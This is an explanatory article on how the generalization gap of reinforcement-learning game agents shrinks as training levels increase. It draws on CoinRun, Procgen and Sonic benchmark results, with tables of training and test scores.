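# How the generalization gap of game-playing agents depends on the number of training levels

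## Levels, seeds and the generalization gap

The generalization gap of a game-playing agent is the difference between its average score on the levels it trained on and its average score on new levels. An agent trained on a hundred levels of a platform game may finish almost all of them and still fail about one new level in three. The gap usually shrinks as the number of training levels grows. Since about 2018, researchers have been measuring how fast it shrinks, mostly in video games, because a program can generate as many levels as an experiment needs.

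These agents are trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. At each timestep the agent receives an observation, which in most of these games is a small colour image of the screen, and picks an action, such as stepping right or jumping. The game then advances and sometimes gives a reward, which is a number. An episode is one run of the game from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each possible action given the observation, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

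Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built a game called CoinRun to study the gap (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past stationary and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward. The episode ends when the character takes the coin or dies, or after 1,000 timesteps.

Before such games existed, researchers commonly scored agents on the environments they had trained on. The usual test was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games in which an agent meets nearly the same situations over and over. OpenAI's blog post about CoinRun, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, likened this to testing on the training set. A high score on such a test doesn't show whether the agent has learned a skill or memorized a route. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019),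 which introduced a suite of sixteen generated games, raised the same concern.

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) imitated the Atari setup on the Procgen games by making every episode follow one fixed sequence of levels. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, but almost none of that competence carried over when the researchers chose the sequences at random.

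### How a seed becomes a level

A generator is a program that builds a level by making many random choices under a set of rules. The seed is a whole number that determines those choices, so the same seed always produces the same level. CoinRun's generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high each section is, and how often obstacles appear. In the Procgen games, the generator also picks the artwork and when enemies appear. Levels of one game can therefore differ a great deal. In Procgen's Maze, for example, the grid can be as small as 3 by 3 cells or as large as 25 by 25.

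The seed determines nearly everything that happens in a Procgen level except the agent's actions. The game adds no further randomness from one timestep to the next, and the level seed determines even the movements of the erratic enemies in Chaser. Replaying a seed with the same actions therefore produces the same episode. In principle, an agent could memorize a sequence of actions for each training level that works every time.

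An experimenter picks a training set by picking seeds. According to the documentation of DI-engine, a reinforcement learning library, two Procgen settings fully determine the set, one for the lowest seed and one for the number of levels. Setting the number of levels to 0 gives the unbounded level set, in which practically every episode uses a new level. CoinRun has 2^32 seeds, a little over four billion, and an agent in the unbounded condition saw roughly two million levels during training, of which only a few hundred would be expected to be repeats. Such an agent has no fixed set to memorize, and its score is a useful reference for what the same network can reach on new levels in the same training time when training levels are unlimited.

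Procgen's easy and hard modes are different distributions of levels, and difficulty varies widely within each. The designers believe that more than 99% of the levels in each game are solvable but do not guarantee it, so even a perfect player might fall slightly short of the maximum score.

### The gap as a formula

Suppose D is the distribution of levels that the generator produces. The experimenter draws N levels from D, call them c₁ to c_N, and trains an agent on those alone. Training ends with a policy π. Write R(π, c) for the expected return of that policy on level c. Then

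gap(N) = (1/N) · [R(π, c₁) + … + R(π, c_N)] − E[R(π, c)], with c drawn from D.

The first term is the training score and the second is the test score. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the general version of this definition, treating a whole game as one "contextual" decision problem. Each episode has a context, hidden or visible, that stays fixed during the episode and may change between episodes. In Procgen the context is the level seed, which is drawn from a short list in training and from all seeds in testing.

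Nobody can compute either term exactly, so experimenters estimate both by letting the trained agent play. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues averaged over 10,000 episodes for each number in their CoinRun experiments. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) used 2,500 episodes on Procgen, each with a newly sampled level. The test is zero-shot, which means the agent does not learn further on the new levels before or during it. The full distribution also contains the training levels, but this hardly matters because even 16,000 training levels make up fewer than four in a million of CoinRun's seeds.

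The policy depends on which N levels the experimenter drew and on the network's random initial weights, so two runs at the same N give different gaps. For this reason, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues repeated their main CoinRun experiment five times with fresh training sets. Some measured gaps are slightly negative. In one unbounded condition, the agents averaged 98.11 on training levels and 98.29 on test levels. This difference is smaller than the spread between runs, so there is no reason to treat it as more than noise.

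### Where the analogy with supervised learning stops

In supervised learning, a model learns from labelled examples, such as photographs labelled with the objects they show, and its generalization gap is the error on new examples minus the error on the training examples. In reinforcement learning, the gap is the return on the training levels minus the return on new levels, because a high return is good and a high error is bad. In both settings, the training and test sets come from the same distribution, and a learner that fits chance features of a finite training sample performs better on that sample than on new data.

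Unlike a labelled photograph, a level contains hundreds or thousands of possible situations, and the agent's behavior determines which ones it encounters. An agent that dies at the first obstacle in every level sees only the openings, even if it trains on a thousand levels. Its training data therefore change as it improves. The N levels are independent draws from the generator, but frames within a level closely resemble each other, so neither the number of levels nor the number of frames measures how many "examples" the agent has had. Errors also compound at test time. One wrong jump on a new level can put the character somewhere it never reached in training, and the policy has to choose its next action from there.

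Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning in a more fundamental way. With a limited number of training levels, many accounts of how the game works fit everything the agent has experienced. That experience doesn't determine which account is right on a new level, so the agent is in much the same position as a player who can see only part of the screen, even when the whole screen is visible. They call this implicit partial observability. They show that a reinforcement learning agent generally cannot do well while ignoring this uncertainty, though a supervised model often can. To address the problem, they propose an ensemble-based method, which improved generalization on Procgen.

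### A small gap is not a good score

Suppose two agents play a game with a top score of 100. The first scores 95 on its training levels and 70 on new ones, a gap of 25. The second scores 30 and 28, a gap of 2. Ranking the agents by gap would favor the second, even though it scores lower on both training and new levels. Kirk and colleagues point out that an agent that presses buttons at random has an expected gap of about zero, because it has learned nothing from its training levels. In some Procgen games, Cobbe and colleagues found a fairly small gap "only because both training and test performance are poor".

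The gap is still worth reporting. The test score equals the training score minus the gap, so a better test score can come from stronger play overall or from less overfitting, and you can't tell which from the test score alone. Kirk and colleagues add that someone about to use an agent in a new setting may prefer a lower test score with a small gap, because the agent's performance is then less likely to drop far below its training level. They advise judging agents by the test score first and using the gap as a supplement, for instance to break ties. That seems right, particularly for experiments on the number of levels, where the gap can narrow because the test score rises or because the training score falls.

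Comparing games needs one more step, since each game has its own scale. Procgen's designers convert a raw return R into a normalized return,

(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

where R_max is about the best possible return and R_min is what an agent can get trivially. In hard mode these limits are 5 and 10 for CoinRun, and 1.5 and 35 for the shooting game StarPilot. A raw gap of 4 points is therefore 0.8 of the useful range in CoinRun and only about 0.12 in StarPilot.

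Zero on this scale corresponds to R_min, which the designers obtained by training a policy with its observations masked out. Such a policy can still learn actions that earn reward without seeing the game, like running right and jumping. Trumpp and colleagues describe zero as equivalent to a random policy, but the random floor, the score of an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random, is a separate quantity and may be lower.

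### Levels, timesteps and visits

Three numbers describe how much training an agent had, and people mix them up easily. The level count N is how many different levels the agent could meet. The number of timesteps is how many actions it took in total. The number of visits is how often it played each level, and it follows from the other two:

visits per level ≈ timesteps / (N × average episode length).

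In the CoinRun experiments, every agent trained for 256 million timesteps, regardless of the number of training levels. OpenAI gives an average episode length of 100 timesteps, so each agent played about 2.56 million episodes.

| Levels in the training set | Timesteps | Visits to each level (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 256M | 25,600 |
| 500 | 256M | 5,120 |
| 4,000 | 256M | 640 |
| 16,000 | 256M | 160 |
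| Unbounded | 256M | 1 |

These figures are rough, because episode length varies with the level and with how soon the agent dies. They still rule out both ends of the range OpenAI gave when it said that agents with fixed training sets saw each level "thousands to millions of times".

An experiment that raises the number of levels but holds the total timesteps fixed gives the agent more variety and also less practice on each level. So when the gap shrinks as levels are added, part of the reason may be that the agent had fewer chances to memorize any one level. Keeping the number of visits to each level constant between 100 and 16,000 levels would take 160 times as many timesteps, which few laboratories would pay for.

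### The learning algorithm and the two networks

Most of these studies train their agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). The current policy first plays many copies of the game at once. The algorithm then goes over this batch of play several times, changing the network so that actions that turned out better than expected become more probable and the others less so. It measures this with the advantage, which compares the rewards that followed an action with the network's own estimate of how well things would go. Large changes based on one batch can ruin a policy, so PPO limits them. It computes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and, with the usual setting of 0.2, stops rewarding increases in the ratio above 1.2 for good actions and decreases below 0.8 for bad ones.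 For example, if a good action had a probability of 0.5, the objective stops rewarding an increase once it reaches 0.6. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalized score of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without any. PPO optimizes return only on the training levels, so any improvement on new levels is a by-product.

The policy is a neural network that turns the picture into action probabilities. One of two recurring designs, Nature-CNN, has three convolutional layers, each of which slides small filters across the picture and records where certain patterns occur. It is named after the journal *Nature*, where Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues introduced it in a 2015 paper on Atari games.

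IMPALA-CNN is deeper, with 15 convolutional layers. It is the larger of two networks used in *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018). The name can be confusing because IMPALA itself is a system for training agents on many machines at once. An "IMPALA-CNN agent" in the CoinRun and Procgen studies usually uses only the network and learns with PPO.

Trumpp and colleagues describe a network that passes the picture through three successive stages with 16, 32 and 32 filters. Each stage has one convolutional layer, a pooling step that halves the width and height, and two residual blocks of two convolutional layers each. A residual block adds its input back to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. The three stages turn a Procgen picture of 64 by 64 pixels into an 8 by 8 grid with 32 values per cell. The network flattens this grid into a list of 2,048 numbers and condenses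 it, typically to 256, before it computes the action probabilities. In 2026, Trumpp and colleagues still treated PPO as the established baseline for Procgen and this set of layers as the standard, though they used a wider version.

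## Tests on held-out levels of Sonic the Hedgehog

Before OpenAI built CoinRun, its researchers tested agents on human-designed levels from commercial games. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) used 58 levels from three Sega Genesis games: *Sonic the Hedgehog*, *Sonic the Hedgehog 2* and *Sonic 3 & Knuckles*. In all three, the player runs and jumps, mostly from left to right, to reach the end of each level. The researchers held out 11 levels for testing and left 47 for training.

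### The split and the scoring

A Sonic game consists of zones, most of which contain two or three acts, and each act counts as one level. Acts in the same zone tend to share textures and objects but have different layouts. To choose the test levels, Nichol and colleagues randomly picked zones with more than one act, then randomly picked one act from each. The training set therefore includes at least one other act from the same zone as each test level. For example, Green Hill Zone Act 2 is a test level, and Acts 1 and 3 are training levels. The test is easier than one on a wholly new zone would be, because the agent sees mostly familiar scenery and objects in a new arrangement.

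An agent earns 9,000 points for distance if it reaches the end of a level, whatever the level's length, and a proportional share if it gets partway. Finishing also earns a bonus for speed, which falls steadily from 1,000 points at the start to zero at 4,500 timesteps, so an agent that finishes in half that time scores 9,500 points. The episode ends after 4,500 timesteps (about five minutes of play) or when the agent loses a life.

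Rewarding distance can mislead an agent, because some routes double back. In Labyrinth Zone Act 2, an average player spends 20 to 30 seconds going left and then recovering the lost ground before the score passes its earlier peak. The researchers therefore changed the training reward so that their learning agents earned reward only for getting farther than they had been in that episode, and lost nothing by turning back.

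The game also has a one-in-four chance of delaying each action by one frame, so a memorized sequence of button presses is less reliable than it would be in Procgen, which has no such randomness.

An agent gets 1M timesteps on each test level, about 18 hours of game time, and may keep learning throughout, so the test is not zero-shot. Its score on a level is its average return over all the episodes it plays there, so poor early episodes count as much as later ones. The final score is the average over the 11 levels. The test was designed to be easier than zero-shot play but harder than a test with unlimited practice.

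### Gains from the training levels

Nichol and colleagues ran PPO in two ways. In the first, they trained a new network from random weights on each test level. In the second, which they call joint training, they first trained one network on all 47 training levels together, using 188 copies of the game (four per level) and averaging each update over the experience from all the copies. They then fine-tuned this network, continuing its training on each test level under the usual 1M limit.

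They did the same with Rainbow, an algorithm that learns to predict the return from each possible action and trains repeatedly on stored past play. They also wrote a script called JERK that doesn't take the screen image as input. It moves Sonic right with occasional jumps, moves him back when he stops making progress, and replays its best action sequences more and more often.

| Player | Practice on training levels | Average score during the test | Score at the end of the test |
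|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 1,488.8 | 1,755.1 |
| JERK | None | 1,904.0 | 2,306.8 |
| Rainbow | None | 2,748.6 | 3,706.3 |
| Rainbow, joint training | 47 levels | 2,969.2 | 3,704.2 |
| PPO, joint training | 47 levels | 3,127.9 | 3,926.3 |
| Humans | Two hours | 7,438.2 | Not reported |

The human score comes from four people who played each test level for one hour. They scored more than twice as much as the best algorithm, although they had far less time on each level.

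Joint training roughly doubled PPO's score, so something the network learned on the 47 levels was useful on the other 11. It raised Rainbow's average score during the test by only about 220 points, and by the end Rainbow scored the same with joint training as without. Even jointly trained PPO beat Rainbow from scratch on only six of the 11 levels. Nichol and colleagues wrote that their best transfer results were not much better than their best results from scratch. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), which announced a contest based on the benchmark, states that transfer learning "can have a large and reliable effect". The effect was large for PPO, but the other results make "reliable" harder to defend.

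The benefit to PPO was also uneven. On Green Hill Zone Act 2, joint training raised the average score from 2,477.6 to 8,769.3, above the human average of 8,166.1. This level accounts for about a third of PPO's total gain. On Star Light Zone Act 3, joint training lowered the score from 2,134.4 to 1,445.3, even though the jointly trained network had scored 6,363.6 and 8,336.1 on the zone's other two acts.

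The reported margin of 116.9 points on the joint PPO score reflects repeated runs on the same 11 test levels. If those levels are treated as a random sample, the differences between them give the average a standard error of about 700 points. With so few levels, a different sample could easily have changed the score by more than the gap between joint PPO and Rainbow.

### When more joint training stopped helping

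Nichol and colleagues tracked the joint PPO network over hundreds of millions of timesteps of training. They measured how well it played without further learning and, periodically, how well it played after fine-tuning on the test levels.

After roughly 50M timesteps, the training score kept rising but the fine-tuned test score did not. The researchers suggest treating this as the point where the network starts to overfit. Split evenly over the 47 training levels, 50M timesteps is a little over 1M per level, about as much as the test allows on each new level. Episodes last at most 4,500 timesteps, so the network had played each training level at least 230 times by then.

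The zero-shot score levelled off much earlier, after the first few million timesteps. For tens of millions of timesteps after that, joint training kept making the network a better starting point for learning new levels but barely improved how well it played them without further training. The network may have been learning to recognize things like ledges and enemies, which would help an agent find a route through a new level faster, though it would still have to find one. The curves alone aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

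### Playing new levels without fine-tuning

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 Sonic levels and tested them zero-shot on 11 unseen ones. They trained the agents to a score of about 5,000 on the training levels, then tested them from various starting positions in the unseen levels. Agents with Nature-CNN averaged 1,052 and agents with IMPALA-CNN averaged 1,130, only about a fifth of their training score. The test format may explain part of the drop, because an agent that starts partway through a level has less distance left to cover.

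The same researchers found one cause of the gap using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that most affect a network's choices. The maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. An agent that plays a level similarly each time reaches the same place at about the same time, so it can use the timer to decide when to jump, but only on levels it has already practiced. Agents that saw only the scoreboard still reached a reward of 5,000 on the training levels.

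When Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the test score rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with Nature-CNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA-CNN. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the improvement is probably real, but it closed only a small part of the gap. The maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which correlate with progress too because they move backward as the character moves forward.

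These results show that fine-tuning can hide much of the generalization gap. In the original benchmark, the joint PPO network averaged 5,083.6 on its training levels and finished at 3,926.3 on the test levels, after training for 1M timesteps on each test level. The difference was about 1,160 points, compared with about 3,900 in the zero-shot test. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but the smaller figure is clearly not a generalization gap in the usual sense.

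The agents also had not mastered the levels they trained on, although Cobbe and colleagues recalled in their later blog post about CoinRun that agents were "great at the training levels" in Sonic. The joint PPO network scored above 9,000 on nine of the 47 training levels but below 3,000 on 16 others. Many training levels were too hard for it, so its failures on new levels could come from that difficulty as well as from overfitting.

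### The Retro Contest

OpenAI ran its contest from April to June 2018. Entrants could train their agents on any games or data, but the agents then had only 1M timesteps on each test level. The test levels were made for the contest, so nobody could have trained on them beforehand.

OpenAI reported that 923 teams registered and 229 of them submitted an agent. During the contest, a public leaderboard ranked agents on five rough levels that the organizers had made with a level editor. Teams could see their scores and watch videos of their agents, and they averaged about 20 submissions each, so they had many chances to tune their agents to those levels. For the final ranking, OpenAI therefore tested the top ten entrants on 11 other levels made by skilled designers, with three runs per level. The order changed only a little, which suggests that tuning to the leaderboard levels did not determine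 which teams ranked highest.

| Entry | Final score | Starting point on each test level |
|---|---|---|
| Dharmaraja | 4,692 | PPO network trained on other levels |
| mistake | 4,446 | Rainbow from scratch |
| aborg | 4,430 | PPO network trained on other levels |
| OpenAI's joint PPO | 4,070 | PPO network trained on other levels |
| OpenAI's joint Rainbow | 3,843 | Rainbow network trained on other levels |
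| OpenAI's Rainbow | 3,498 | Rainbow from scratch |

The winning team, Dharmaraja, modified joint PPO so that its agent saw the screen in color instead of grayscale, could press more combinations of buttons, and earned extra reward for reaching screens it had not seen before. The second-place team, mistake, added a convolutional layer to Rainbow and adjusted its settings. It also tried joint training, but this made its agent worse. Its agent began the test levels far behind those of Dharmaraja and aborg, yet finished 16 points ahead of aborg's. Practice on other levels gave an agent a head start, but a well-tuned agent without that practice could catch up within 1M timesteps.

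Alexandre Borghi, who competed alone as aborg, came closest to testing the effect of the level count. He added training levels from the Sonic games for the Master System and Game Boy Advance. He also changed the network and retuned the fine-tuning settings, after noticing that the first 150,000 timesteps on a new level were unstable. His agent beat OpenAI's joint PPO by 360 points, but we can't tell how many of those points came from the extra levels.

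### Why the group turned to generated levels

Measuring how the gap depends on the number of training levels requires changing that number and keeping everything else the same. Nichol and colleagues always trained their joint agents on 47 levels, so their results show the gap for only one number of levels. They could have measured it for smaller numbers by training on subsets, but the games didn't contain enough levels to reach 500 or 5,000. Adding levels from other Sonic games, as Borghi did, also adds new scenery and objects, so the kind of level changes along with the number. A level generator avoids this problem because it can produce any number of levels under the same rules.

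Fine-tuning on the test level also makes scores harder to interpret, because an agent that scores well after 1M timesteps may have generalized to the level immediately or memorized a route quickly. JERK, which memorizes routes without using the picture, scored higher than PPO trained from scratch. Nichol and colleagues acknowledged that mastering a Sonic level involves some memorization, and that algorithms good at memorizing from little experience might not be good at other tasks.

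Christopher Hesse, Oleg Klimov and John Schulman co-wrote both the Sonic benchmark paper and the CoinRun paper. Cobbe and colleagues later wrote in the Procgen paper that agents had struggled to generalize from the few Sonic levels available and that progress had been hard to measure. CoinRun also separates training levels from test levels, but it is a simpler game with a practically unlimited supply of levels, and its agents are tested without fine-tuning. Cobbe and colleagues concluded from their CoinRun experiments that good generalization takes far more training levels than earlier work on transfer had used.

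## Level-count sweeps in CoinRun and two companion games

Cobbe and colleagues trained separate agents on CoinRun level sets of very different sizes while keeping everything else the same, which was not possible in the Sonic games because they had too few levels. They then repeated the sweep in two companion games, CoinRun-Platforms and RandomMazes. The generalization gap became small in all three games, but this required a few thousand training levels in CoinRun and tens of thousands in RandomMazes.

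### The game and the experiment

The designers kept CoinRun simple enough that an agent given enough training levels and time learns to play nearly all levels well. In Sonic, an agent might fail on a new level just because the level is too hard for it, but CoinRun's simplicity mostly rules this out.

A very good player needs between 50 and 500 timesteps to reach the coin, depending on the level's difficulty. The generator samples the three difficulty grades equally often, so agents can learn to run and jump on easy levels before they manage the hard ones.

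The agent sees a picture of 64 by 64 pixels centered on its character. A single picture doesn't show whether the character is rising or falling, which matters for timing a jump, so the game paints two small squares in the upper left corner that show its horizontal and vertical velocity. The researchers also tried showing the agent several recent frames or giving its network a memory. The results followed the same pattern, but the agents generalized less well. This may be relevant to the two companion games, where the agents had a memory.

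Each sweep consisted of nine agents. Eight trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth on the unbounded level set. At the start of every episode, the game drew a level at random from the agent's set. All nine trained with PPO for 256M timesteps under identical settings, playing 256 copies of the game in parallel.

With five repeats for each of the two networks, the experiment took 90 training runs and about 23B timesteps in total. Each final score is averaged over 10,000 test episodes, so its sampling error is about half a percentage point or less.

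### CoinRun results

A score is the percentage of levels in which the agent reached the coin. The table gives averages over the five repeats, with gaps in percentage points. Each test score is the training score minus the rounded gap, so its last digit is approximate.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN training | Nature-CNN test | Nature-CNN gap | IMPALA-CNN training | IMPALA-CNN test | IMPALA-CNN gap |
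|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.6 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 17.1 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 4.9 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
| 12,000 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 2.7 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 0.6 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.5 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 0.3 |

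With 100 training levels, Nature-CNN and IMPALA-CNN perform almost identically. Both finish nearly every level they trained on and about two-thirds of the new ones. Their results diverge quickly as training levels are added, and IMPALA-CNN does better on new levels with 500 training levels than Nature-CNN does with 4,000.

The gaps also shrink for somewhat different reasons. Between 100 and 8,000 levels, Nature-CNN's gap narrows by 27.8 points, but 10.5 of those come from a lower training score. IMPALA-CNN's training score falls by only 1.3 points over the same range, so nearly all of the reduction in its gap comes from better play on new levels.

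With the unbounded level set, the IMPALA-CNN agents finished about 98% of levels and the Nature-CNN agents about 91%. Nature-CNN's training score of 89.2 with 16,000 levels is therefore close to its limit for this amount of training, and more levels would not have raised it to IMPALA-CNN's.

### What "thousands of levels" means

Cobbe and colleagues wrote that Nature-CNN overfits substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels and that they could still see some overfitting at 16,000. People often shorten this to the claim that an agent needs thousands of levels to generalize, which leaves out the architecture. Nor is 4,000 a special threshold. Nature-CNN still has a gap of 11.8 points there, whereas IMPALA-CNN's gap is already down to 1.8.

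The number of levels needed depends on the network and the acceptable gap. For a gap below 20 points, 500 levels were enough for IMPALA-CNN, while Nature-CNN needed 2,000. For a gap below 2 points, they needed 4,000 and 16,000 levels, respectively. "Thousands" is therefore a fair summary for a gap of a few points, but it is too high for IMPALA-CNN if a gap of almost 20 points is acceptable.

Variation between repeats also limits how small a gap these experiments can detect. At 12,000 levels, IMPALA-CNN's training score had a standard deviation of 0.56 points across repeats, about the size of the gap itself. Five repeats are too few to establish whether the last two or three gaps in its column, all small, really differ from one another.

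### The earlier test on hard levels

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues published two sets of CoinRun test scores. In an earlier version of their paper, they tested agents only on hard levels to spread the agents' scores further apart, while the training scores still covered levels of every difficulty. The training scores are identical in both versions, so the researchers evidently kept the same agents and changed only the test. Their released code also uses only hard levels for testing.

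| Training levels | Nature-CNN on new hard levels | IMPALA-CNN on new hard levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30.46 | 30.35 |
| 1,000 | 39.40 | 66.41 |
| 4,000 | 50.57 | 87.23 |
| 16,000 | 70.25 | 94.39 |
| Unbounded | 77.16 | 95.51 |

Subtracting these scores from the training scores overstates the generalization gap. For Nature-CNN trained on 16,000 levels, it gives a gap of 19.0 points instead of 1.7. The same subtraction gives 13.7 points in the unbounded condition, where the agent had no fixed set of levels to overfit, so most of the 19.0 points reflect how hard the test levels are rather than how unfamiliar they are.

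Comparisons down a column are still sound, because every agent in it faced the same kind of test. On new hard levels, Nature-CNN's completion rate was 6.9 points lower with 16,000 training levels than with the unbounded set, while IMPALA-CNN's was 1.1 points lower. Nature-CNN therefore did overfit at 16,000 levels, and the hard levels made this easier to see.

### CoinRun-Platforms

In CoinRun-Platforms, the levels are larger and contain several coins scattered across platforms, with moving monsters in between. The agent has to explore and sometimes retrace its steps. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting all of them earns another 9, so the average score depends heavily on how often an agent clears the level. The episode ends when the agent has every coin, when it dies, or after 1,000 timesteps.

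An agent that explores needs to remember where it has been, so Cobbe and colleagues added an LSTM to IMPALA-CNN, which carries information from one timestep to the next. They did not paint velocity into the picture, because the agent can use the LSTM to infer it from successive frames. The game is much harder than CoinRun, so they trained each agent for 2B timesteps, about eight times as long. They repeated the sweep three times rather than five.

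| Training levels | Training score | Test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.04 | 2.22 | 11.82 |
| 400 | 12.16 | 5.74 | 6.42 |
| 1,600 | 10.36 | 8.91 | 1.45 |
| 6,400 | 11.71 | 11.38 | 0.33 |
| 25,600 | 12.23 | 12.21 | 0.02 |
| 102,400 | 13.84 | 13.75 | 0.09 |
| 409,600 | 15.15 | 15.18 | −0.03 |
| Unbounded | 15.96 | 15.89 | 0.07 |

With 100 training levels, the agents lost more than four-fifths of their score when they moved to new levels. At 1,600 levels the gap was 1.45 points, several times larger than the uncertainty from three repeats. At 6,400 levels it was 0.33, which is within the noise. The researchers estimated that overfitting ends at around 4,000 levels, but they trained no agent on 4,000, so the figure is interpolated between two tested level counts.

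Adding levels kept raising the test score after the generalization gap had closed. The score rose from 12.21 with 25,600 levels to 15.89 with the unbounded set, while the gap stayed near zero. The training score rose too, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set is generally harder to fit. Stopping at 25,600 levels because the gap had closed would have meant missing almost a quarter of the test score reached with the unbounded set.

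### RandomMazes

RandomMazes looks much simpler, with no monsters to avoid or jumps to time. The agent walks through a square maze 3 to 25 cells wide and receives a fixed reward for reaching the goal within 500 timesteps. However, the agent sees only the 9 by 9 patch of cells around itself, so most of a large maze is out of view. The agents again used IMPALA-CNN with an LSTM. They trained for 256M timesteps, with three repeats.

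| Training levels | Training score (%) | Test score (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.09 | 68.13 | 23.96 |
| 2,000 | 93.57 | 74.08 | 19.49 |
| 4,000 | 92.94 | 77.79 | 15.15 |
| 8,000 | 98.47 | 83.33 | 15.14 |
| 16,000 | 99.19 | 87.49 | 11.70 |
| 32,000 | 98.62 | 93.07 | 5.55 |
| 64,000 | 98.64 | 97.71 | 0.93 |
| 128,000 | 99.06 | 99.10 | −0.04 |
| 256,000 | 98.97 | 99.21 | −0.24 |
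| Unbounded | 98.83 | 99.36 | −0.53 |

At 16,000 training levels, IMPALA-CNN's generalization gap in CoinRun is 0.3 points, but the gap in the mazes is still 11.7 points. The maze gap falls below one point only at 64,000 levels.

From 4,000 to 8,000 levels, the agents improved by about 5.5 points on both training mazes and new ones, so the gap stayed the same. The scores at 4,000 levels varied by 1.5 to 1.9 points between repeats, so this plateau may be due to chance, but any curve fitted to this table has to pass through it.

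### Comparing the three games

The next table gives the smallest set of training levels in each sweep for which the gap was below a chosen threshold. For CoinRun-Platforms, the gap is a percentage of 20 points, the score at which an agent trained on unlimited levels eventually levelled off. The true crossing point lies between the set size shown and the next smaller one in the sweep.

| Gap below | CoinRun, Nature-CNN | CoinRun, IMPALA-CNN | CoinRun-Platforms | RandomMazes |
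|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 2,000 | 500 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| 10 points | 8,000 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 32,000 |
| 5 points | 8,000 | 4,000 | 6,400 | 64,000 |
| 2 points | 16,000 | 4,000 | 6,400 | 64,000 |
| 1 point | Not reached | 8,000 | 25,600 | 64,000 |

By a loose standard, RandomMazes needs about as many training levels as CoinRun does with the weaker network, but by a strict standard it needs 16 times as many as CoinRun with IMPALA-CNN. A game's difficulty is a poor predictor of how many levels it needs. CoinRun-Platforms took far longer to learn than RandomMazes, yet its generalization gap closed with roughly a tenth as many levels.

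### Why mazes need more levels

Maze size is part of the explanation. In the earlier version of the paper, maze agents trained on 16,000 levels finished 67% of mazes more than 20 cells wide, compared with 87% of new mazes of all sizes. Agents with unlimited training levels finished 98% of the large mazes, so the network could learn to solve them but needed many more examples.

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues had found something similar in a different maze game, where an agent collects objects with positive rewards and avoids those with negative ones. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 mazes in three grades of difficulty. The training reward reached its maximum in every case, but the test reward was lower for harder mazes and smaller training sets. They used A3C, an older learning algorithm, so the benefit of more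 levels isn't limited to PPO.

The games also differ in how much of the solution carries over from one level to the next. In CoinRun, heading right is always correct, and levels are built from the same recurring obstacles. An agent that has learned to jump over a pit can use the skill almost everywhere. In a maze, turning left at a junction may be right in one layout and wrong in a nearly identical one.

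CoinRun agents rely on features that stay constant across levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents trained with the coin always in the same place ignored it when the researchers moved it. Agents trained on Procgen mazes with the cheese always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. CoinRun's held-out levels keep the coin at the far right, so they don't test whether the agent can find it, and generalizing to them is easier than it looks.

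*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) showed that a maze agent can do well in training while understanding very little. The researchers hid the walls and the goal, so the agent saw only its own position, and gave it a memory. After training on 128 mazes, it solved 85% of them. It could bump into walls, work out from its movements which maze it was in, and follow the route it had memorized. On new mazes, it did about as well as a random policy.

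The same researchers also trained agents on 200 Procgen mazes with a reward for reaching places unlike those already visited in the episode. These agents performed 1.7% worse on new mazes than on the training mazes, compared with 38.8% worse for agents trained to reach the goal. The mazes came from the same generator in both cases, so the number of levels an agent needs depends on what it has to learn as well as on how varied the levels are. A habit such as following the wall, unlike a memorized route, works in any maze.

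When Ghosh and colleagues trained PPO on only 50 Procgen mazes, its score on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it had started from. An agent that relies on memorized routes may repeat the same wrong turn until time runs out, whereas a random policy keeps trying other corridors.

Memory is probably a third factor, though it's hard to judge how much it matters. An agent in RandomMazes needs memory because it can't see the whole maze, but memory also helps it recognize a maze it has played before. Zisselman and colleagues found that adding memory to agents trained to reach the goal made them overfit more in Procgen's Maze with 200 levels. Cobbe and colleagues wondered whether a different kind of recurrent network would generalize better. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the CoinRun-Platforms agents had the same LSTM and needed far fewer levels.

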